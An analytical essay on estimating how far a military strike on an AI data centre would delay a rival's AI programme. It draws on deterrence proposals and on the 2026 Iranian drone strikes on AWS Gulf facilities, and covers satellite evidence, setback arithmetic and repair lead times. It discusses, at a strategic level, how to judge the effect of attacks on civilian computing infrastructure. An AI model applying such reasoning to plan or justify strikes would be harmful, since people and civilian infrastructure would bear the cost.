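# Assessing the damage and setback after a strike on an AI facility

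## What a damage assessment has to find out

A battle damage assessment estimates what an attack hit, what stopped working and how that affected the enemy's wider capability. Armed forces developed the practice for bridges, airfields, factories and power stations. In the past few years, some writers on AI policy have discussed attacks on a newer target, the data centres where companies develop advanced AI.

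A strike on an AI facility is meant to delay a rival in reaching some capability, so a damage assessment has to find out whether it did. The attacker can't tell this from smoke and a collapsed roof alone. The developer may have lost a year, or it may be able to continue in another city where it has copies of its work and spare chips.

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East (Brookings, *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, 2026). Those were commercial cloud facilities, but the proposals that raise the question of setback concern the places where a state or company trains its most capable models.

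### Where the question comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, brought the idea to a wide audience in a March 2023 essay for Time magazine. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the weeks or months of continuous computation that produce a model. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and had in mind a country outside the agreement that was assembling a large cluster of AI chips. This would enforce a ban that binds everyone, including the state that launches the strike.

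In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply deterrence theory to AI. As Oscar Delaney summarises their argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they predict that great powers will fear for their security and survival if a single rival builds artificial superintelligence, a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important domain. Great powers will therefore use force to stop one another from racing towards it, through cyberattacks on foreign AI data centres or even kinetic strikes (attacks with bombs and missiles) on the computing and energy infrastructure that training needs. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that expects rivals to sabotage its bid for dominance has less reason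 to make one. The three consider kinetic attacks likely unnecessary, since a state can try espionage, covert sabotage and cyberattack first. But the threat deters only if both sides believe that sabotage would delay its victim by a meaningful amount of time, and that belief depends on an estimate of the damage.

The latest contribution, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), drew the most attention. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it on 27 August. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is second in charge of Indo-Pacific research at CNAS and a former national security official in the Obama administration. He examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks, would affect competition between the United States and China. Stokes does not judge whether or when AGI will arrive. He assumes it is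 imminent or already exists, and works through the choices the two governments would face while both pursue it, when one is close to having it, when only one has it, and when both do.

Two of Stokes's nine recommendations bear directly on damage assessment. He wants Washington to develop a technically sophisticated way of tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, and to hold a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. None of the nine calls for a strike. He discusses bombing as one of the things a state could do about a rival that is ahead. The state could also try sabotage, by physical infiltration or cyberattack, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls kinetic attack "the final option" and ranks it as the most dangerous. These passages circulated under a TechRadar headline, *Bomb Chinese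 data centers to prevent development of AGI*, which is much stronger than the passages themselves.

At an online event on the report, Stokes went further and said that US agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Azernews reported his remarks in *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, relaying the South China Morning Post. Most of that intelligence would concern the period before an attack, such as how close the rival is and where it does the work. But a case for using force also needs an estimate of what the force would achieve. That estimate is a damage assessment made in advance, with all the unknowns of one made after a strike but without any wreckage to examine.

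Chinese commentators responded angrily to the proposal. Guancha (观察者网), in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), relayed the charge that it is extremely reckless because it uses a technological hypothesis that nobody has yet realised to justify attacking Chinese civilian infrastructure, and so pushes a technological contest towards open war. Global Times, in *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, equated talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure with terrorism and noted that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. It warned that the global digital order will collapse once any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids can count as a "strategic threat", and called for open international cooperation on AI instead.

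Some of this criticism treats Stokes as an advocate of options he lists as a last resort. Global Times acknowledges that he concedes such options could create severe tensions and a danger of military escalation. But the objections don't depend on how one reads him. Anyone making an honest estimate of the setback also has to determine whether the feared technology would ever have arrived and what the other side would do in return.

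### What an AI data centre does

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of specialised chips. The chips sit in servers mounted in racks, and a fast internal network lets many thousands of chips work on a single calculation. Storage systems hold the training data and the results. Electrical equipment brings in power and converts it for the machines. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, which a cooling plant has to remove.

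The thing a developer wants from all this is compute: computing capacity available for AI work, usually counted in chips or in operations performed. The compute that goes into one training run is a simple product:

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of running time

As a round-number illustration, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in total. A strike can reduce any of the four factors in that total. It may destroy chips, or it may only slow or stop them, in which case the loss depends on how long the interruption lasts.

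The training run produces a set of model weights, the numbers that constitute the model. The weights start out close to random. The training software feeds the model data, measures how wrong its outputs are, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Because hardware fails even in peacetime, the software also saves checkpoints at intervals, which are copies of the unfinished run from which the developer can continue after a fault.

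Developers also use the same kind of chips to test ideas at small scale before committing to a large run (experiments) and to run finished models for users (inference). Two sites with identical chips can therefore matter very differently to the development of the next model, depending on what each was used for that month.

### Three levels of assessment

The US armed services, in their joint doctrine on targeting, divide battle damage assessment into three levels.

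The first step is physical damage assessment, in which analysts estimate the extent of blast, fragment and fire damage from what they can observe or infer. At a data centre, they might find that fire has gutted one of three computing halls.

Functional damage assessment estimates how well the target can still do its job and how long the enemy would need to repair or replace what was lost. The functional loss can be larger or smaller than the physical damage suggests. If the two undamaged halls have no electricity, the site does no computing until power returns. If the gutted hall had not yet received its chips, and the other two were running again within a week, the site has lost very little of that season's computing.

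The highest level is target system assessment, in which analysts compare the overall effect of the attack with the commander's objective. A target system is the whole set of facilities and resources that together give the enemy a capability. For an AI developer, this includes its other data centres, any capacity it can rent, its staff, its stored copies of weights and code, and its chip suppliers. If a second site takes over the interrupted run, the developer's ability to produce the model may hardly change, even if the first site is destroyed.

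Evidence becomes scarcer as an assessment moves from the building to its computing capacity and then to the wider system. A photograph can provide evidence of damage to a roof. Judging whether the computing halls beneath it still work requires other signs, such as heat or power use, and judging the effect on the whole system requires knowledge of sites that weren't attacked.

Commentators easily confuse the levels. TechRadar noted that US military capabilities went offline after Iran hit the Amazon sites, and took this as a sign that bombing is fairly effective at neutralising AI systems. The outages are good evidence of functional damage, because they show that users lost a service. But an outage alone doesn't show whether it will delay anyone in building a more capable model, which is a question at the level of the system.

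### Setback and baseline

An attacker whose objective is delay needs the top level of the assessment to come out in units of time. Setback is the difference between when the rival reaches a stated milestone after the strike and when it would have done so without it:

setback = date of the milestone after the strike − date of the milestone without the strike

The second date belongs to the baseline, the estimated course of the rival's programme had there been no strike, which nobody can observe. Suppose analysts expected a rival to finish a model in 12 months, and after a strike it finishes in 18. The setback appears to be six months. But if a late delivery of chips would have pushed the finish to 16 months anyway, the strike delayed the rival by two. If the work was running ahead and would have finished in 10, the strike delayed it by eight. The ruins look the same in all three cases, and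 any error in the baseline produces an equal error in the estimated setback.

Uncertainty about the two dates partly cancels. If the milestone is much harder to reach than analysts think, both dates move later, and the difference between them may change less than either date does. An analyst can therefore be years out on when a rival will build some system and still have a usable estimate of how much the loss of one site delayed it. Errors that affect only one date do not cancel. For example, a government that responds to a strike by spending heavily on the damaged programme changes the post-strike date without changing the baseline. Writers on the subject dispute whether strikes could do more than delay a programme, and public estimates of how far the June 2025 strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme ranged from months to years.

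The choice of milestone matters as much as the arithmetic. People who discuss such strikes worry about AGI, but it is a poor milestone. Stokes allows that its emergence may be neither discrete nor observable, in which case nobody could tell, even in hindsight, when it arrived or when it would have arrived without the strike. He also judges that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. If the programme was not heading for AGI, its baseline has no AGI date from which to calculate a delay. Guancha's complaint about a hypothetical technology therefore points to a technical difficulty as well. Analysts can measure the delay better if they use a milestone they can define, such as the completion of a training run of a given size, but the attacker cares less about that milestone.

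### Whose delay

Three quantities go by the name of delay, and the number for one is often a bad guide to the others.

The narrowest setback is a delay to a single training run. Suppose a developer is 60 days into a 90-day run when a strike takes its site down. It has a day-old checkpoint stored in another city and needs 21 days to prepare a second site of equal speed. The run ends 22 days late, because the developer also has to repeat one day of work. If the second site is only half as fast, the remaining 31 days of work take 62, and the run ends 53 days late.

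The delay to the developer's programme can be larger or smaller than that. The second site was presumably already in use. If it was running experiments for the next model, those now have to wait, and the next model may be delayed by more than the present one was. If it was serving customers, the developer may lose revenue but no research time. The developer might also have abandoned the interrupted run anyway, in which case losing it barely delays the programme.

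Then there is the gap between two states. For a state that leads,

new lead = old lead + rival's setback − the leader's own setback

where the setback is that of each country's most advanced developer. A strike that ruins the second-best developer in a country may leave the lead where it was. And the last term need not be zero. Let the attacker lead by six months and cost its rival four. The lead grows to ten. If retaliation, or the loss of imported chips in the crisis that follows, then costs the attacker five months of its own, the lead falls to five, which is less than it had before it attacked. Global Times's reminder about two nuclear powers belongs in that last term, although a nuclear exchange would make any count of months absurd.

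The proposals behind this question depend on different numbers. Stokes's scenarios depend on the gap between Washington and Beijing. MAIM depends on whether a particular bid for dominance has stalled and whether the state behind it expects the next attempt to fail too. Yudkowsky is concerned with the earliest date at which anyone builds a dangerous system. If a leading state set its rival back by a year and continued its own programme undisturbed, it would widen the gap by a year but gain no time by Yudkowsky's measure.

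## Judging from outside whether a struck data centre still works

The first evidence usually comes from satellite or drone images. Analysts compare images from before and after the strike, looking for holes in the roof, burn marks, debris and broken equipment outside the building. Fire engines at the site suggest that a fire is still burning or has only just gone out. If cranes and lorries arrive some weeks later, someone has presumably decided that the building is worth repairing.

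How much an image shows depends on its resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. At a resolution of three metres, each pixel covers nine square metres, so a hole the size of a small car may appear only as a slight change of shade. Images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites, which anyone can download free, have a resolution of ten metres at best. Military satellites and the best commercial ones resolve details well under a metre across, but even their images don't show what is under the roof.

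Most of the damage that determines whether the machines will run is not visible from outside. Water from hoses and sprinklers runs into halls that never caught fire. Smoke leaves soot and acidic residue on circuit boards, which can corrode the metal or cause short circuits weeks later, so a hall that looks untouched may need cleaning before it can be safely switched on. Electrical protection equipment cuts the supply when it detects a fault, so a site can lose power with very little broken. The owner may not know whether the chips are intact, wet or scorched until engineers have tested them.

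Satellite images leave some questions about a data centre unanswered even when it has not been attacked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares the visible features of two AI sites, a data centre in Ajman in the UAE and xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis, with the milestones that the companies announced. It identifies points on which the images are inconclusive. After a strike, analysts may have no announcements to compare with the images.

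Functional damage can be much larger or smaller than it appears in images. A strike that leaves one hole in a roof can stop all computing if the fire brigade cuts power to the whole building and soaks two halls to save a third. An analyst who estimates lost computing from the area of burnt roof would put that loss far too low. The same method would put the loss from a burnt-out hall far too high if the hall held no chips.

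### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

Analysts cited by DefenseScoop say the Iranian strikes of March 2026 probably caused the first publicly confirmed combat damage to a large cloud data centre run by a US company. The strikes also left an unusually full public record, because the owner had to keep thousands of customers informed.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sells its services by region. Each region contains several availability zones (three in the UAE region), and each zone has one or more data centres. The zones are far enough apart that a fire or power failure in one should leave the others running.

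AWS reported that at about 12:30 UTC on 1 March, objects struck a data centre in one of its UAE zones, causing sparks and a fire. The fire department shut off the power, including the generators, while it fought the fire. Early the next morning, a second UAE zone and a zone in Bahrain lost power. Just after midnight UTC on 3 March, AWS attributed the damage in both countries to drones. It said drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and one had struck close to a facility in Bahrain. The strikes had caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply, and water used to fight the fires had caused further damage in some places.

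AWS had designed S3, its main storage service, to survive the loss of a whole zone, and S3 ran normally after the first strike in the UAE. When the second zone failed, attempts to store or fetch data began to fail at a high rate. Customers could not start new virtual machines anywhere in the region, and the web console they use to manage their systems malfunctioned. How much a hit disrupts service therefore depends on what the owner has already lost elsewhere, which an image of the newly damaged building can't show.

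Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again on the night of 23 March. Amazon did not elaborate on the extent of the damage or how long the disruption would last, according to The National's *AWS Bahrain operations disrupted for second time this month* (2026). On 1 April a fire broke out at a Bahraini telecoms facility that houses AWS equipment. Cantech, a technology vendor that relayed the Financial Times and Reuters on its blog, attributed the fire to Iranian missiles. AWS later wrote that it lost a second Bahrain zone in April, and with it the whole region. In the summer Iran claimed further missile strikes on two sites there.

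Over the same months, the company's public forecasts of recovery grew steadily worse.

| Date in 2026 | What AWS said publicly about recovery |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Restoring the first UAE zone is "multiple hours away" |
| 2 March | Recovery in the UAE and Bahrain will take "at least a day" |
| 3 March | Recovery will be "prolonged", given the physical damage |
| 30 April | Bahrain is unavailable and the UAE region unreliable; restoring normal operations will take "several months" |
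| 15 September | AWS cannot restore access to data and resources that existed only in one UAE zone or only in Bahrain |

In the September update AWS added that it was replacing the affected infrastructure in the UAE and would next report on Bahrain in early 2027. It also listed the third UAE zone as affected, without explaining what had changed since March, when it had described that zone as operating normally. In mid-November 2026 AWS still listed both regions as disrupted and had posted no update on either since September.

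An attacker who believed AWS's first-day forecast would have put the functional loss at a few hours. The forecast may have been honest, since AWS was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on, and engineers who can't switch on a hall have little evidence of what still works. By the second day, AWS was describing a longer job that included repairs to the building, cooling and power systems, coordination with the authorities and safety checks for its staff. The owner of a bombed site may need weeks to assess the damage itself, and until then its sincere statements can be badly wrong.

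### How the facts came out

AWS's status page attributed the trouble in the UAE zone to a "localized power issue" for the first five hours, which readers would have taken for an electrical fault, before it mentioned the objects and the fire. AWS used the same phrase for the second UAE zone, and more than 17 hours passed before it disclosed that drones had directly hit two UAE facilities. The Stack put the gap between the first report of disruption and the confirmation of drone strikes at nearly 36 hours, and noted that Amazon declined to provide information outside the status system. AWS put the first impact at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time in one message, but in a later one it reported that the zone had been without power from about 4:00.

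On 3 March, AWS stopped updating the public status page. It said that the immediate phase was "now better understood" and that it would write to affected customers through their private dashboards. The next entry came eight weeks later. When drones disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March, Amazon confirmed it in a short public statement that gave no details of the damage, and W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* found that the latest entry on the status page was still from 3 March.

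AWS's customers supplied much of the missing information. The database company MongoDB runs part of its service on AWS and has to tell its own customers when that service fails. On 25 March, MongoDB's running log of the outage, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), repeated AWS's description of one impaired zone in Bahrain. A day later MongoDB warned that its customers could not modify their database clusters there and that the clusters might not work normally. On 1 April it reported that workloads in Bahrain were not operational and that nobody could move them to another region. AWS did not publicly call the region unavailable until 30 April, four weeks later.

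Other customers' reports added smaller details. Grafana's *Complete outage in prod-me-central-1* (2026) records the failure of the company's monitoring service in the UAE. On 3 March, Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) reported that Amazon's management console was working again but that most of the underlying services were still offline. This was more useful to an outsider than news of the console alone, because a working console is easy to mistake for a working data centre.

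A customer's outage is better evidence of when a site fails than of when it recovers, because the customer can restore its service by moving elsewhere. The software company Kong moved all its regional services to a failover region within days, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* reports that the ride-hailing and delivery platform Careem migrated overnight and announced full service the next day. Neither recovery is evidence of the state of the halls in the UAE. AWS could also restore some functions by changing its software while the buildings were still out of service. On 3 March it reported that customers could again retrieve newly written S3 data, but that full access to older data would have to wait until it restored the infrastructure.

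Public status labels can mislead. On 3 September MongoDB marked its incident as resolved to improve the experience of people using its status page, but explained in the same message that the outage was still going on. Software that collects only the labels would have recorded a recovery that day.

Counts of affected services are no more reliable. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported 37 services listed as disrupted in the UAE at the end of April. Months later, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 130 affected services, five of which had recovered, according to ABNA's *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu*. AWS's log shows five services on the UAE list returning to normal on 15 September. All five are worldwide services, including Route 53, which directs internet traffic to the right addresses, and CloudFront,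 which delivers web content from many locations. If these are the five that the newspaper counted, their return to normal is not evidence of recovery in the UAE buildings.

### Claims of total destruction

ABNA, an Iranian news agency, reports that the attacks wrecked all three data centres in Bahrain and completely destroyed one of the UAE zones. This is how the attacker's side read a narrower statement from AWS, which said that it could not restore access to resources and data hosted exclusively in those places. For Bahrain, AWS added that it had exhausted every option for restoring data that customers had not moved in time. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, concludes that customer data was permanently lost in both countries, which is a fair reading. But the loss of data doesn't establish that the buildings were destroyed.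 Water may have ruined the storage drives in a hall that is still standing, or the site may be too dangerous to work in.

The same article describes OpenAI's five-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi as completely suspended. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in late October that construction on the major Gulf projects had generally continued, with no broad stoppages, and that the UAE was considering changing the plan for its five-gigawatt campus.

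The closest thing to a count of damaged machines comes from a leaked internal AWS document, obtained by Business Insider and summarised by Centrum.cz. According to the document, one facility in Dubai took a direct hit and suffered significant structural damage. Fourteen server racks were out of action and another five were affected, water from the firefighting had entered the building, and the cooling had failed. A second facility had an indirect hit and a smaller fire, and a third had local network trouble.

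Nineteen racks is a small number for a cloud data centre, which can hold thousands. If the count is complete, water and the loss of cooling and power must have caused most of the failures, and overhead images show those poorly or not at all. But the document may record an early inspection, and it differs slightly from the public account. AWS had spoken of two direct hits in the UAE, while the document lists one direct and one indirect, so even an outsider who had obtained it would have had to decide which account to believe.

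### What the images added

SynMax, a company that analyses satellite data, examined four energy and technology sites in the Gulf after the strikes, using images with three-metre resolution. Its most significant finding was a visible change to the roof of an AWS data centre in the UAE. SynMax concluded from this that the strikes were not a "scorched earth" response, and that any damage too small to show in the images appeared manageable. It called visual confirmation the most reliable measure of actual downtime.

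SynMax was probably right that many media accounts of the physical damage were speculative, and it was open about the limits of its image resolution. But the later record contradicts it on downtime. AWS took months to assess its UAE region, then gave up on recovering what existed only in one of the zones. An image of a roof at three-metre resolution could not have distinguished that outcome from a week's interruption.

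The images from the summer raise a different problem because they came from the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the Iranian force that claimed the attacks. It published high-resolution pictures of two damaged data centres in Bahrain. Bloomberg checked the claim against Sentinel-2 images, which are independent but much coarser, and found damage at both, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. ICTbusiness reports that one of the two is part of a site that the telecoms operator Batelco runs and where AWS keeps equipment. W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* checked AWS's status page for confirmation of an Iranian strike claim and found the entry of 30 April still at the top.

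These images are decent evidence that something hit the two sites, but the Bahrain region had been out of service since April. An analyst who had only the images and knew that AWS was down in Bahrain would naturally blame the summer missiles for an outage that began months earlier. The missiles may still have ruined equipment from which AWS had hoped to recover data, and contributed to its announcement in September. AWS has not said whether they did, and an outsider cannot tell from images of the roof.

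Without information from Amazon or its customers, the record of the Gulf strikes would consist of a changed roof in the UAE, damage at two sites in Bahrain, a fire that the Bahraini interior ministry confirmed, and the claims of the force that launched the missiles. From this, an analyst could say with some confidence that Iran had hit data centres, but could not tell that the UAE region had lost two of its three zones, or which zone held data that AWS would never recover.

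### From a cloud company to a training site

The Gulf sites were commercial. When Amazon opened the UAE region in 2022, it named a bank, an investment company and the UAE health ministry among its customers in the Middle East and North Africa. Nobody has shown that a leading AI developer was training its most capable models in the damaged halls. The case is therefore better evidence of how outsiders learn about damage than of how a strike would harm such a developer.

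Outsiders learned most of what they did because AWS had to tell its customers, including banks and software companies, to copy their data and leave. Misleading them would have hurt AWS. A secret training site has no outside customers to warn, so its owner can stay silent or lie in whichever direction is useful. A government that wants to look unhurt will claim that work continues, and one that fears a second strike may prefer the attacker to think the site no longer works.

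A company that sells access to its models is an intermediate case. It probably has a public status page, and if the machines that answer users' questions go down, outsiders will notice within minutes. But a training run has no outside users, so the company could lose one entirely while its status page showed no problems. It could also divert chips from training to keep serving customers, which would hide the loss even better.

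The attacker's intelligence services would have more evidence than journalists had in the Gulf. They have sharper images and may be able to measure heat, intercept messages or recruit someone who has walked through the building. If the target is a commercial cloud, they could also rent a server there, since AWS sent its private notices to affected customers and customers can see when their own machines stop responding. The services couldn't do this with a training cluster that accepts no outside users, and a cluster with no internet connection won't respond to a probe whether it works or not.

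AWS reported publicly on services, data and power, but never on how many processors survived, which is what an attacker of a training site most wants to know. It left this out because its customers had no reason to care which physical machine did their work. For them, the disaster was losing data that existed only in Bahrain. A developer with copies of its data in another city would worry much more about the chips.

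The design of a cloud region also makes its behaviour under attack a poor guide to how a training site would behave. AWS spreads its services over separate zones so that customers can keep running if one fails, and in the UAE this worked until a second zone failed. A large training run ties thousands of chips into one calculation, so it can stop when a small part of the cluster fails, even if cloud customers would hardly notice the same damage. But it may also restart sooner than a cloud region could, because a state in a hurry can run a half-repaired hall in conditions that Amazon would consider too unsafe for its staff or too unreliable for customers such as banks.

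The owners of future sites are responding to the strikes in ways that will make damage harder to assess from outside. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* relays a Reuters report that the UAE is considering whether to disperse the facilities of its planned AI campus and use underground and blast-resistant construction. If the halls were underground, an overhead image taken after a strike might show a crater and some disturbed earth, but no roof for the analyst to inspect.

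## How long repair or rebuilding takes

Once analysts have some idea of what a strike broke, they can estimate when the site will work again by finding the longest chain of jobs in which each must finish before the next can start. Project managers call this chain the critical path. Adding up the time for every job would give far too high a figure, because crews and suppliers work on many jobs at once.

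Suppose a damaged site needs new power equipment, which takes 12 months, new cooling plant, which takes 6, repairs to the building, which take 4, and new chips, which take 3. Those times add up to 25 months. But if all four jobs go ahead in parallel, the site is ready when the slowest one finishes:

repair time = the largest of 12, 6, 4 and 3 = 12 months

Most of the 12 months might be spent waiting for a transformer, which converts electricity from one voltage to another. If the owner of a site with the same physical damage has a spare and can finish the power work in, say, 2 months, cooling becomes the slowest job and the site is ready in 6 months.

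The jobs may also depend on one another. If the crew can't install the cooling plant until the building is sound, the total time depends on how the six months of cooling work are split between delivery and installation. If delivery takes five months and installation one, the plant arrives after the four-month building repair is over, and the site with the spare transformer is still ready in six months. If delivery takes one month and installation five, the crew can't begin installing until the end of month four, and the site is ready in nine months.

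Uncertainty about how long each job will take lengthens the expected recovery time. If two independent jobs run in parallel and each is equally likely to take 6 months or 12, each takes 9 months on average. But the chance that both finish in 6 months is only one in four, so the average wait for both is 10.5 months. An analyst who estimates recovery from average delivery times will tend to predict it too early.

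A site can restart in stages. If half of its computing capacity returns after 6 months and the rest after 12, the owner loses the equivalent of 9 months of the whole site's computing.

### Delivery times for equipment

A large data centre takes power from the grid at high voltage, and transformers bring the voltage down in stages. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and demand exceeds what their factories can produce. The International Energy Agency surveyed the industry for *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) and found that buyers needed up to four years to secure large power transformers and that average waits had almost doubled since 2021.

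US figures are similar. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, in *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times*, put the average wait for a transformer at around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. Power Magazine reports that the wait was 128 weeks, about two and a half years, in the firm's survey for the second quarter of 2025.

Waits for power transformers may have stopped growing. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) gives waits of more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 months for the largest. Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*, an account of Rystad's research, adds that some large units still take three to six years, but that growth in waiting times has largely stalled over the past year. pv magazine USA (2026) reports that PwC analysts put the wait for high-capacity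 units at up to four years. Much of the difference comes from how each source defines "large", so an analyst needs to know the size of the missing unit before using these figures.

Other equipment tends to arrive sooner. Power Peak Digest gives a wait of 24 to 32 weeks for standard medium-voltage switchgear, the switches and breakers that control and protect circuits. The property services firm JLL puts the average for all data centre equipment at 33 weeks. According to Connect CRE, JLL finds the longest waits for transformers, generators and chillers (which produce cold water for cooling), so generators and chillers should take more than 33 weeks. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of what determines where companies build AI data centres, gives a wait of two to three years or more for large gas turbines, which some sites use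 to generate their own electricity.

Transformer waits are probably shorter in China, though the evidence is indirect. Power Peak Digest reports that one Chinese manufacturer, JSHP Transformer, delivered medium-sized distribution units to the United States in six months and very large transmission units in a year, when some American and European factories were quoting three to six years. A buyer in China would also avoid the time spent on ocean shipping. *Data Centers at Risk*, from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, reports that China makes over 70 per cent of the world's transformer steel, while the United States has only two plants that can build the large transformers it needs.

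All of these waits are for an ordinary customer who joins the queue, which the owner of a bombed site may not have to do.

### How fast developers build new sites

If a site can't be repaired, or repair would take too long, the owner can build another. Construction time is therefore a rough upper limit on how long the capacity will be missing. Epoch AI, a research organisation, dates the construction of large AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. The table combines Epoch's dates with those that Phillips-Robins and colleagues give for Abilene and New Carlisle.

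| Site | From start of work to first operation | Power capacity at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | about 4 months | 139 MW |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | about 8 months | 239 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 13 to 16 months | 147 MW |
| Amazon–Anthropic, New Carlisle, Indiana | within 18 months | nearly 500 MW |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | about 20 months | 42 MW |

Colossus 1 was built the fastest. Fortune (2024) reported Elon Musk's claim that his company xAI built it in 122 days "from start to finish". Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of work to 24 April 2024 and lists 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips as online 131 days later, on 2 September.

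xAI saved time by starting with an empty factory, so it had walls and a roof on the first day. According to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*, it also arranged power on a schedule that often ran ahead of the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that it used mobile gas generators and ran turbines before it had formal air permits. Installing the chips took very little of the time. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood cites Nvidia's figure of 19 days between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training.

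Much of the permanent equipment came later. Epoch AI's images show that workers were still connecting a second substation in March 2025 and had finished a third only by February 2026. When xAI replaced its first chillers with cooling towers in autumn 2025, Epoch AI's estimate of the site's working capacity fell by about a fifth for some weeks. An owner who repairs a damaged site with temporary equipment may face a similar interruption when replacing it.

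At Colossus 2, xAI again used an existing building, batteries and gas turbines, with the turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that xAI took six months to reach 200 megawatts, compared with about 15 months for similar sites. Epoch AI's dates suggest it took closer to eight months.

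Even xAI, the fastest builder, missed its forecast for Colossus 2. When Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) was published, xAI expected to take 12 months to bring the site to a gigawatt of total power. More than 13 months after work began, the computing equipment had about 490 megawatts, which implies roughly 640 megawatts for the whole site at Epoch AI's usual ratio. The site passed a gigawatt within the next ten weeks.

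Most developers are slower. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate typical times to first operation of 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. In their US sample, projects that generated their own electricity took 13 months on average, and those that relied on the grid took 25. They raised these to 18 and 30 months for their final estimates, partly because the sample probably favours fast projects. They also assume that reaching full capacity takes another year after first operation.

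In the Chinese case with the best public dates, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that crews were clearing land in October 2023 and the first AI building was running in June 2025, about 20 months later. Later buildings there took about two years each from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, and a similar one at Huawei's Wuhu campus took an estimated 550 days. China has a reputation for building faster than this. TechRadar's *'They can build a hospital in a weekend'* reports a warning from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that China builds data centres far faster than the United States. Huawei may have been short of chips or in no hurry, so these dates are weak evidence of how fast China could rebuild in an emergency, but they do not support assuming that it could do so in a few weeks.

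Construction times can underestimate the maximum time needed to rebuild, because they are counted from when work on the land begins or the company announces the project. The developer may have ordered the equipment with the longest delivery times well before then. DCNN's *Global data centre build-out projected to require $3tn* reports that developers order materials up to 24 months in advance. The owner of a bombed site had no chance to order ahead, so it has to add that wait unless it can use equipment bought for another project.

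Repair estimates based on new construction can also be too high. A damaged site may still have its land, permits, drawings, trained staff and grid connection, which a new project spends much of its time obtaining. If the walls and roof are sound, the owner can also skip most of the building work. Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which covers the interior, racks and network, and allows longer if power or cooling is late. Colossus 1 is closer to this kind of repair than to building on an empty field.

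### What shortens a repair

The quickest way to get replacement equipment is to use existing stock or divert deliveries from other sites. Connect CRE reports that some developers keep six to 12 months' worth of stock to speed up construction. A company in the middle of a large expansion also has equipment arriving for its other sites. Between early April and mid-June 2026, Colossus 2 grew by about 456 megawatts of computing equipment, more than three times what Colossus 1 had when its first 100,000 chips came online. An owner building at that pace could re-equip a damaged site the size of Colossus 1 at that stage by diverting a fraction of what it already had on order. The site that was due to receive the equipment would then open later, so an analyst who assumes a quick repair must also count that delay.

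Governments can speed up permitting. The Abilene site received its first permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying, and at New Carlisle construction and air-quality permitting went ahead in parallel. A government that treats the repair as a wartime priority could waive most permits. This would save months only if the work was waiting on permits rather than on equipment from a factory.

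Temporary power lets a site restart before its permanent supply is ready. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counts about 1.5 gigawatts of generating capacity across the two sites, mostly on-site gas and batteries. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that US developers typically need one to two years to procure on-site power, and that GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, is sold out through 2028. Smaller turbines are easier to get, but generators that the owner already has, or that the state can take from less urgent users, could save far more time than new ones.

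A government can move an owner to the front of the queue. In the UAE, officials can direct state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say China can similarly override local opposition, speed up permits and direct capital.

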